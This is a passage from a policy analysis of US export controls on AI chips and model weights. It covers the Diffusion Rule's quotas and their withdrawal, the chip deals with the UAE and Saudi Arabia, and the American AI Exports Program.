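The four US companies could have had 840,000 H100e in one country, nearly 17 times the quota. A quota country could therefore have hosted a great deal of compute, but most of it would have belonged to a few foreign companies, or to local ones that met US conditions. Winter-Levy confirms that officials intended this because they wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers.

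The percentages also gave companies a reason to build at home. Once an operator reached 7% in a country, it could add one more chip there only after installing about 13 elsewhere (1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3). It could reach the 7% ceiling in at most three quota countries, leaving 4% of its chips for the rest. Few operators were near these limits in early 2025. CSIS, citing SemiAnalysis, put more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity in the United States and more than three quarters in the United States and the exempt partners.

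### Keeping the weights of advanced models at home

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set in training, can run the model on their own chips, so limits on chips alone would not have kept advanced AI from adversaries. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep them private, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Winter-Levy notes that no model met that threshold at the time. CSIS put GPT-4 and its contemporaries at around 10²⁵ operations.

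The control did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also did not apply to closed models weaker than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

Companies from the United States and the exempt partners could store controlled weights in almost any country if the building was secure. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for everyone else. A Brazilian hospital, for example, could have used an advanced US model running in an American company's data centre in São Paulo, but a Brazilian cloud company could not have expected to get a copy of the weights. The control also covered weights produced abroad with chips subject to US rules. Approved operators could not train models with controlled weights in quota countries or for companies based there, but they could adapt an existing one if that took no more than a quarter of the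 original training operations.

According to CSIS, the aim was to keep the quota countries at least a generation behind the frontier. It also thought that they would probably lack the compute to train a model beyond 10²⁶ operations. The quota itself was larger than that suggests. At their peak rate on 8-bit numbers, 49,900 H100s do about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they would need

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

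At a more realistic third of that speed, the run would have taken five weeks. A single buyer would have needed the country's entire quota of chips, all connected in one place, which was unlikely with many buyers competing for licences. But the bigger obstacles were the limits on what approved operators could do and on who could hold the model's weights.

### Partners outside the circle

CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their place in the quota group "bitterly", given their support for US security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. It suspected that, besides loyalty, BIS had considered whether a country's export controls and enforcement matched those of the United States. The division fitted poorly with the EU's single market, because moving a large number of chips from Berlin to Warsaw would have required a US licence.

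Winter-Levy, who agreed with much of the reasoning behind the rule, replied that most countries would hardly notice the limits because few had the ambition and ability to build large AI data centres. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it would never win. It also named countries that were already building data centres. Malaysia's capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. India had plans for about 3 gigawatts.

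BIS could have solved the problem for Poland or Portugal by adding the country to the list. CSIS proposed an intermediate group, with larger quotas and faster approvals, for countries that agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. Malaysia's case was harder. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, and BIS was worried about Chinese companies getting access to chips in third countries, so a bigger quota for Malaysia would have undermined part of the rule's purpose.

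The rule would have made it easier for some quota countries to buy advanced chips. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia already needed a licence for any such chip. Under the rule, they could have placed small orders without one and expected approval for larger orders until the quota ran out.

### Limits that did not grow

CSIS's most practical objection was that the country quota stayed the same while chips improved. It calculated that 50,000 H100s corresponded to about 22,000 B200s, 13,200 GB300s, or perhaps 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. These counts overstate the loss, since each newer chip does more work, but a country's share of the world's compute would still have shrunk. The quota equalled about 0.25% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that share would fall to 0.03% if the total tripled in 2026 and again in 2027, as it did in 2025.

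BIS's counting method made the quota smaller still for newer chips. By CSIS's figures, a GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, but Epoch AI counts the same generation as about 2.5 H100e. The difference probably arises because these chips score highest with 4-bit numbers. A country that used its whole quota on GB300s would have had only about 33,000 H100e for 8-bit training.

BIS could easily have given countries an allowance that rose over time. It had already done this for approved companies, and theirs rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS declined to set quotas beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry.

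The 7% ceiling caused trouble for Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 170 megawatts of equipment, or some 210,000 H100e at the Abilene campus's power use per H100e. That number of chips is three times Oracle's ceiling at the end of 2025, though some of the money may not have been meant for AI chips. Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Its objection had some merit, because a percentage gives the largest allowance to the largest company, and Google could have placed five times as many chips in Malaysia as Oracle could. A minimum number of chips for every approved operator would have narrowed the gap without changing much else.

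Local companies also faced a less certain approval process. BIS intended to decide on complete applications for worldwide approval within 30 days, but it set no deadline for single-country applications. One passage in the rule required an agreement between the two governments for single-country approval, while another provided only that the United States might seek one. CSIS expected the delays to be expensive. An owner who had borrowed billions for a data centre would have to repay the loans while the racks stood empty, and would probably lease the site to an American cloud company that could fill it at once. BIS could have helped local owners by adding a deadline and resolving the contradiction, but US companies would still have had the advantage of an approval that covered nearly every country.

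### Would countries have turned to China?

Nvidia and Oracle, which both stood to lose sales, lobbied against the rule. Opponents argued that quotas would push most of the world towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba. The administration had worried about this for much of the previous year, but concluded that China had no large surplus of chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still importing and smuggling Western ones.

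CSIS, although critical of the rule, agreed with its defenders about the near term. It cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of 2025, while US laboratories and cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million far more powerful chips in the United States alone. The defenders' answer was strong in 2025 but, as Winter-Levy acknowledged, it would have weakened as Chinese production grew. No amendment could have removed this problem; BIS could only have loosened the quotas as Chinese supply improved.

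CSIS was more concerned that countries such as India and the Gulf states would accept the rule in public and then gradually reduce their dependence on the United States, as it expected them to do. They could make simpler chips of their own that were good enough for everyday uses, and they might also turn to open models. The rule did not cover open weights, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already offered good open models to anyone. However, CSIS acknowledged that a developer cannot prove before training that it will publish the model, so cloud providers might refuse to rent it the chips. Countries would then have been free to use and adapt other people's open models but not to train large ones.

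BIS could not have answered this objection by changing the rule, because Chinese open models are largely beyond the reach of US export law. Better quotas also could not have removed the underlying complaint that Washington decided how much compute other countries could have.

The rule also had supporters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead with it. CSIS thought Trump was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

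### Withdrawn before it began

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also published guidance that day on diversion and on the risks of using Chinese AI chips. Trump was travelling in the Middle East that week, and the heads of several US companies were there looking for AI investments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). WilmerHale also observed that the new administration kept the old goal of denying advanced technology to adversaries.

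The press release did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the earlier controls continued in practice, and sellers needed licences for sales to about 40 countries and to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent. The Commerce Department drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026.

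The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for exempt partners and small orders, and the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also removed the approval scheme for data centres, which BIS had created in October 2024 and the Diffusion Rule had expanded. BIS wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported.

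Because BIS never enforced the quotas, nobody knows how quickly it would have handled applications, whether companies would have accepted its security conditions, or whether Poland or India would have looked for other suppliers. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its quota each country had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. If countries have since turned to Chinese chips or open models, the unenforced quotas cannot be the main cause. The four months between publication and withdrawal are weak evidence of how companies would have adapted, because many expected Trump to change the rule.

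By Epoch AI's estimate, most of the world's new AI compute went to the United States even without a ceiling on what US companies could build abroad, and the US share kept rising through 2025 and early 2026. The estimate does not cover where companies trained their most advanced models. Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries remained a concern, and in November 2026 BIS imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia, the country that CSIS had expected the Diffusion Rule to hit hardest.

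## Access by bilateral deal: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and run it with several US companies. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and the two governments would cooperate in checking who used it. The number of chips the UAE could get would depend on negotiation rather than a fixed quota.

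### From the announcement to the first chips

Many people in Washington distrusted G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Even after G42 broke with its Chinese partners, Republicans and Democrats worried about the UAE's ties with China. After the deal was unveiled, the administration had no clear timeline for finalising it, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. Abu Dhabi would have to accept US controls that officials had yet to define. These controls would probably ban Chinese technology from the campus and restrict the hiring of Chinese nationals.

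In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, as the Middle Eastern business news service EnterpriseAM reports. By CSIS's figures a GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, so each approval was worth

35,000 × 3.8 = 133,000 H100s

That is over two and a half times the total the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all unapproved buyers in the UAE until the end of 2027, but only about a third of the estimated 100,000 chips that The New Arab reported the campus needs to open its first stage.

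The first chips had arrived by May 2026, a year after the announcement, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* confirms the delivery without giving the number of chips.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, a BIS final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the group of close partners. D:3 covers countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 covers countries of concern for missile technology.

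On its own, that move would have ended chip licensing for nearly every buyer in the UAE. Since May 2025 BIS had enforced its licence requirement for the most powerful chips only in countries on the D:1, D:4 and D:5 lists, except those also in A:5 or the similar group A:6. The UAE had needed licences because it was in D:4. BIS therefore kept a requirement for the UAE alone. A seller needs a licence unless the company that finally receives the chips and all the end users are on a new list of approved entities.

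| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | yes | yes | none |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | yes | no | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | yes | yes | none |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | no, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | no | |
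| All other companies, including state-owned ones | no | no | |

The exception in the third column, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets approved buyers receive military items, some satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power without individual licences, subject to conditions and record-keeping. The eight US companies can use it for items such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres.

An Emirati company that is not on the list is thus worse off than a company in Poland, which could buy the same chips without a licence even though the Polish government had negotiated nothing. Squire Patton Boggs's *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* objects to press reports that described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free for the UAE, because BIS had widened access to licence exceptions rather than removed the licence requirements. Greenberg Traurig's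 *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* likewise warns that some companies may gain less than the headlines suggested.

BIS's approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, so ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, would need a licence to import advanced chips. But it can use chips that others own. In November 2026 it agreed to use OpenAI's GPT models on computers inside the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026).

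Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For Strategic Trade Authorization, BIS promised to consider US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance, but it gave no criteria for chips. Anthropic and CoreWeave are not on the list and would have to apply.

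BIS also set no limit on the number of chips that a listed company may buy. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have had at most about 320,000 H100s in the UAE. Its purchases are now limited by date but not by number, and they remain subject to BIS's separate controls on forbidden users and uses. BIS dealt with renting chips to foreigners in its November 2026 rule.

### "Become U.S. companies"

Under a note to the list in the regulations, G42's and Core42's authorisation "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explained in the rule's preamble, which is not part of the regulations, that the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

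These passages are not fully consistent. As the note is worded, G42 could become a US company by any definition and still lose its status if BIS issued no notice. BIS also did not explain what it meant by a US company. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority to an American owner or place its most sensitive operations under US control with a separate board. BIS had clearer terms available. The same rule describes the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", and elsewhere BIS uses an "ultimate parent" test. Under that test, registering G42 in Delaware would change nothing as long as its parent stayed in Abu Dhabi.

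EnterpriseAM collected three explanations of Washington's purpose. The expiry date may give the administration a way out if, for instance, AI technology reaches China. The administration may also use renewal as leverage in bargaining, alongside the UAE's investment promises. Or it may want a stake in G42, as it has taken one in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel. An expiry date alone would have served the first two purposes. Only the third explains the preamble's phrase about becoming American, although a single phrase is weak evidence.

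G42 held exploratory talks in 2026 about selling a majority stake to a US company, according to a Bloomberg report that EnterpriseAM cites. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already has substantial ties to the United States and keeps its options under review. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company. She thinks the grey area will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

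Becoming an American company would also make it harder for G42 to sell "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa. G42 tells these governments that they can use its computing power and keep legal and political control over their data and workloads, but US investigators with a warrant can demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch".

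If the status did lapse, G42 would probably keep the chips it already had, because the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers. It would need licences for new chips. Oracle and OpenAI have approval with no end date, so they could still put their own chips in the same buildings without licences, provided G42 was neither the recipient nor an end user. The clause could therefore shift ownership of the campus's future chips to American companies even if nobody bought a share in G42.

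### What each side gave

The UAE's biggest promise is to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the first gigawatt of the campus would cost $37.9 billion. That is under 3% of the pledge. It is hard to tell how much of the $1.4 trillion is new, because the ambassador said the UAE had already invested a trillion dollars, and BIS also put existing Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

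Some Emirati spending in the United States is easier to trace. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Core42 is expanding a data centre at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, and in May 2026 it leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

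The security commitments predate the campus. In April 2024 Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion partnership with G42, along with an agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that binds the companies to standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. G42 is now piloting a system it calls a Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every workload on a cluster cryptographically and gives US partners a real-time view of who is using American chips. If it works as the embassy describes, it would show whether a forbidden customer is using the chips over a network, which inspectors cannot learn by counting chips. But G42, the company under scrutiny, runs the pilot, and Jacob Helberg, a US Under Secretary of State, has called it "a voluntary framework". BIS did not make it a condition of the July rule.

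The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. "We are not hedging," the ambassador said in May 2026. The promise covers only AI. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, according to EnterpriseAM.

The war with Iran began in February 2026, after the 2025 bargain, but the UAE's help in it seems to have affected the terms. In the July rule, BIS credited the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, a Reuters report on the rule, Freifeld (2026) described the UAE as an ally of growing importance to Washington's Iran strategy. That position also exposed it to attack, and Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there in March.

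In return, the UAE got chips and treatment as a close US partner for many other sensitive goods. In January 2026 it also joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. American companies got a large customer and a site with cheap energy. Another advantage, according to the 2025 announcement, is that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a model running there to respond quickly.

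### How large is Stargate UAE?

Stargate UAE is the campus's first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI expects the whole gigawatt to be running in January 2028, with 2,021,000 H100e. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, so

2.02 ÷ 20 ≈ 10%

The estimate that Stargate UAE would have a tenth of the world's compute compares a data centre in 2028 with the world stock two years earlier. If the world's compute keeps tripling each year, as in 2025, it will reach 180 million H100e by the end of 2027, and Stargate UAE's share will be about 1.1%. If it grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, the rate Epoch AI measured between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the share will be 1.5%. If it only doubles each year, the share will be 2.5%.

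The projection also depends on a large supply of new chips. Epoch AI estimates 253,000 H100e for the first 200 megawatts, so the other 800 megawatts would have to hold 1.77 million, or 75% more per megawatt. Humain's latest order includes about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips for 70 megawatts. At that ratio, 800 megawatts would need about 240,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, which would be far too few unless the July rule has made that figure obsolete.

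Power is another constraint, even in a country rich in energy. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion piece in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, compares the campus's power needs with the UAE's total electricity use, which was about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025. Data centres used about 3 of those. At full load, the first gigawatt would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times the 2025 total for all the country's data centres. The capacity beyond that gigawatt is still only planned. After the Iranian strikes, officials began to revise the plan, and four of Reuters' sources expect a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

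### Is it running, and for whom?

By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the first 200 megawatts were in operation. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Khazna, the G42-backed company building the data centres, said it was on track to deliver them in the fourth quarter. On 18 November, Epoch AI listed current capacity as zero and expected the two buildings to open around 1 December. But its latest satellite image is from November 2025, when the buildings were half finished, so the listing is weaker evidence than it looks. The UAE Embassy's website gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, but the ambassador in May and Khazna in September both said 200.

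OpenAI already runs models in the UAE. Khaleej Times reports that an Abu Dhabi government project uses OpenAI models on chips in the country's data centres to help officials check food import applications against the regulations. Those chips could be in any Emirati data centre, so the project does not show that Stargate UAE has opened.

Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns, or will own, the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. If so, the site will count as Emirati by location and ownership, while an American developer decides how most of the chips are used. Oracle's role is less clear, since the reported export agreements might let either Oracle or G42 buy the chips.

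Other customers may follow. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). OpenAI has since pulled back from other Stargate sites outside the United States, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name, but OpenAI told Fattah and colleagues that it was making good progress in the UAE.

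### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Saudi Arabia channels most of its AI effort through Humain, which began in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51%, and the oil company Aramco has bought the other 49% for $2.6 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). In November 2025 Humain and G42 had equal approvals. Eight months later G42 could buy chips without a licence, but Humain still needs one. Washington can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user, and Park thinks the licence "may be ephemeral".

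Park offers several reasons for the difference. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status only it and India hold, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, which is more common. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and it is unclear whether Humain works under a similar arrangement. The UAE also agreed its framework six months before Saudi Arabia, though Park advises caution about that explanation. Links with China do not clearly distinguish the two countries, since Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and Emirati funds still own Chinese assets. All of these explanations are inferences, because BIS did not mention Saudi Arabia in the July rule.

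Humain plans to build more capacity than it has ordered chips to fill. It wants 1.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. Its expanded agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is 5% of the 2027 target. The first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 chips for Humain's own cloud, are due by the end of 2026, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are due from mid-2027.

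Humain's orders may already exceed its licence. If Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE and the chip count above are both about right, a Vera Rubin chip provides about seven H100e. Humain's 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would then provide around 150,000 H100e, compared with roughly 88,000 for the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved. Humain would presumably need a further licence, but BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot check whether it has one.

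Like G42, Humain is looking for foreign customers. It has set aside 50 megawatts of its Nvidia order for an unnamed US client. The neocloud Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 more megawatts from late 2027 at a site on the Red Sea coast, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). DataVolt, a separate company, will own and operate the site. Humain plans to sign customers first and borrow against their contracts, so that it relies less on its state shareholders. For now it still needs state money, and in November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to finance up to $667 million of chips and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

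American cloud companies are also building in Saudi Arabia. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028, and Microsoft said its Saudi region would open to customers in November 2026. SemiAnalysis found in *AI Arrives in the Middle East* that Saudi capacity was more scattered than the UAE's and that Humain's role was still unclear.

### Do deals give more control than general rules?

The case for bilateral deals is that a government can ask one partner for things it could never ask of everyone. No general rule would have produced a $1.4 trillion pledge, help in a war or a system for tracking each workload. Washington also has only a few companies to watch in the UAE, and can make their access depend on their behaviour. The fixed end date gives G42 a reason to behave well that permanent status would not.

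The public terms of the Emirati deal, however, are weaker than those of the Diffusion Rule on the security of the chips themselves. Under that rule, G42 would have needed approval as an operator to own a large number of chips, and approval came with yearly security assessments and regular reports on the chips. BIS put no comparable conditions in the July rule. The licences of November 2025 may well contain strict conditions, but G42 does not need a licence for new chips until April 2027, so BIS has given up its usual means of attaching conditions to each sale. It can still end the arrangement, but that would be an excessive response to a small breach.

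If BIS refused to renew G42's status, it would also hurt several American companies. Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. OpenAI is due to use the chips at the campus, and Emirati funds have discussed putting up to $10 billion into its next financing round (Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*). Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, says these ties create "a genuine lock-in effect" and sees them as a reason to expect the cooperation to last.

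Critics are right that bilateral deals can be reversed, but general rules can be just as fragile, as the fate of the Diffusion Rule showed. The practical difference is that a failed deal leaves one company with half-empty buildings, a risk its lenders know about in advance, whereas the end of a global rule takes the same framework away from every company. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, warned of "high-tech real estate with empty servers" if the Gulf states fail to get long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clear US rules.

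The lack of transparency is the more serious weakness. BIS issued the July rule without public comment, and it took effect before it appeared in the Federal Register. The rule does not specify how G42 must change, or what other applicants must show to buy chips without a licence. Hdeel Abdelhady, a Washington export control lawyer, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know all the considerations in the various agreements between the two countries, or how they are linked. No regulation sets out what Saudi Arabia would have to do to get the Emirati terms. Under the Diffusion Rule, a disappointed government could at least compare itself with the published conditions and argue, as CSIS did for Poland, that BIS had drawn the line in the wrong place.

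Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million transaction. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals, though there is no public evidence that it did. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, which their party won, they said they would investigate if they gained control of Congress. The UAE also had other reasons to expect favourable treatment, several of which predated the Trump administration. The Biden administration had made it a Major Defense Partner, and the US and UAE governments had both helped shape the Microsoft agreement in 2024. But BIS published no criteria for judging whether G42 would have qualified without the purchase, so investigators would have to reconstruct the decision from internal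 records and testimony.

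## Promoting exports to allies: packages, conditions and coalitions

The United States negotiated the Gulf deals with one government at a time. The Trump administration also set up a standing scheme, the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies assemble packages of US technology and American officials offer them to buyers abroad. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), President Trump established it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320. The order aims to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries.

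### How a package gets onto the menu

In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked for comments on nearly every part of the scheme, from the definition of the technology stack to federal support for sellers (Federal Register, 2025). The following spring, its International Trade Administration, which helps US companies sell abroad, set out the conditions in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

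Consortia of companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Each needed a lead company, or "anchor member", with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. The largest supplier by value of each part of the package also had to be a member. Applicants did not need a buyer. They named a target country or region, described the foreign competition there and explained why a sale would serve US interests.

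A "full-stack" package must cover five layers, and the conditions for suppliers vary by layer. The last column of the table shows what Salesforce, a US business software company, offers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

| Layer | Condition for suppliers | Salesforce's package |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services | normally at least 51% US content by value | Hyperforce, its cloud architecture, on US infrastructure |
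| Data pipelines and labelling | no company from a country of concern | Informatica |
| AI models | owner at least 51% American, with an exception for open-weight models | its own xGen models and other companies' models |
| Security | no company from a country of concern | no separate product named |
| Applications | no company from a country of concern | Agentforce, a platform for AI agents |

Companies from "countries of concern", a category in US defence law that includes China, may not be members, subcontractors or local partners.

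The 51% test for hardware counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a proposal consisting mainly of Nvidia chips might fail the test. The department presumes that a proposal has enough US content if it passes, but can also accept one that fails.

The conditions for models also allow some foreign participation. An open-weight model from a French developer would be eligible if a US company deployed and supported it, but one from China's DeepSeek would not. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the models or most of the hardware, but only for a package sold in its own country. The call for proposals uses the term "National Champion Enterprise" for such a company. The press, however, used "national champions" for the American companies it expected the department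 to select, including Nvidia and OpenAI, as in the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.

### What a place on the menu is worth

The department consults the State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy departments and the White House science office before deciding on a package. It promises to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, and does not rank them. US officials then introduce the consortium to foreign governments, may lobby for it, and refer it to federal lenders. One of these lenders, the Export-Import Bank, launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026. BIS also gives priority to the consortium's export licence applications, but none of this support guarantees a loan, a licence or a sale.

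Faster licence review helps sellers most when their customers are in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. It does very little for sales to Germany or Japan, because BIS does not normally require a licence to send chips there.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had planned to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, which would have put the last decision at about 20 September. It announced the first 33 packages on 16 November. They have 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Some of the other 45 applications may still be under review.

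Neither Stan nor the Free Press Journal reports a buyer for any of the packages. That is weak evidence against the programme, because the packages had been on offer for less than three weeks by early December.

Sales alone would not prove that the programme works either. In June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat it as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might sell to another ministry without the programme. The department did tell applicants they would have a stronger case in markets where US help could sway a buyer choosing between American and, for example, Chinese technology, but it reserved the right to accept packages for any foreign market.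 To show that the programme made a difference, the department would have to publish which buyers had been considering a Chinese offer.

On 30 November the department opened a second route, for consortia that form around a single deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. The 33 designated consortia may also sell some of their layers without the others, so a buyer never has to take the full stack.

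### The draft rule of early 2026

While one part of the Commerce Department prepared to promote exports, another was drafting a rule to restrict them. The rule would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed some form of government-to-government undertaking, according to Republic World (2026). For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring foreign countries to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees, according to a document seen by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026).

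The administration listed the draft for review on 26 February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation" and withdrew it on 13 March. A US official said it had always been a draft and all discussions were preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to reach global AI dominance while protecting national security.

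Close allies would have been worse off under the draft than under the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule let a company from Germany or Japan buy any number of chips once it had signed a certificate. Under the draft, the same company would have needed US approval, and a large order would have drawn in its government. The threshold of 200,000 chips was also lower than it sounds. An order of that size for Nvidia's B300 chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, comes to

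200,000 × 2.5 = 500,000 H100e

That is half the size of Stargate Abilene in November 2026, and a site that size would cost about $15 billion by Epoch AI's figures. A European company could therefore have reached the threshold with a single campus. Its country would then have had to invest in American data centres as well, or offer guarantees it had never needed to give before.

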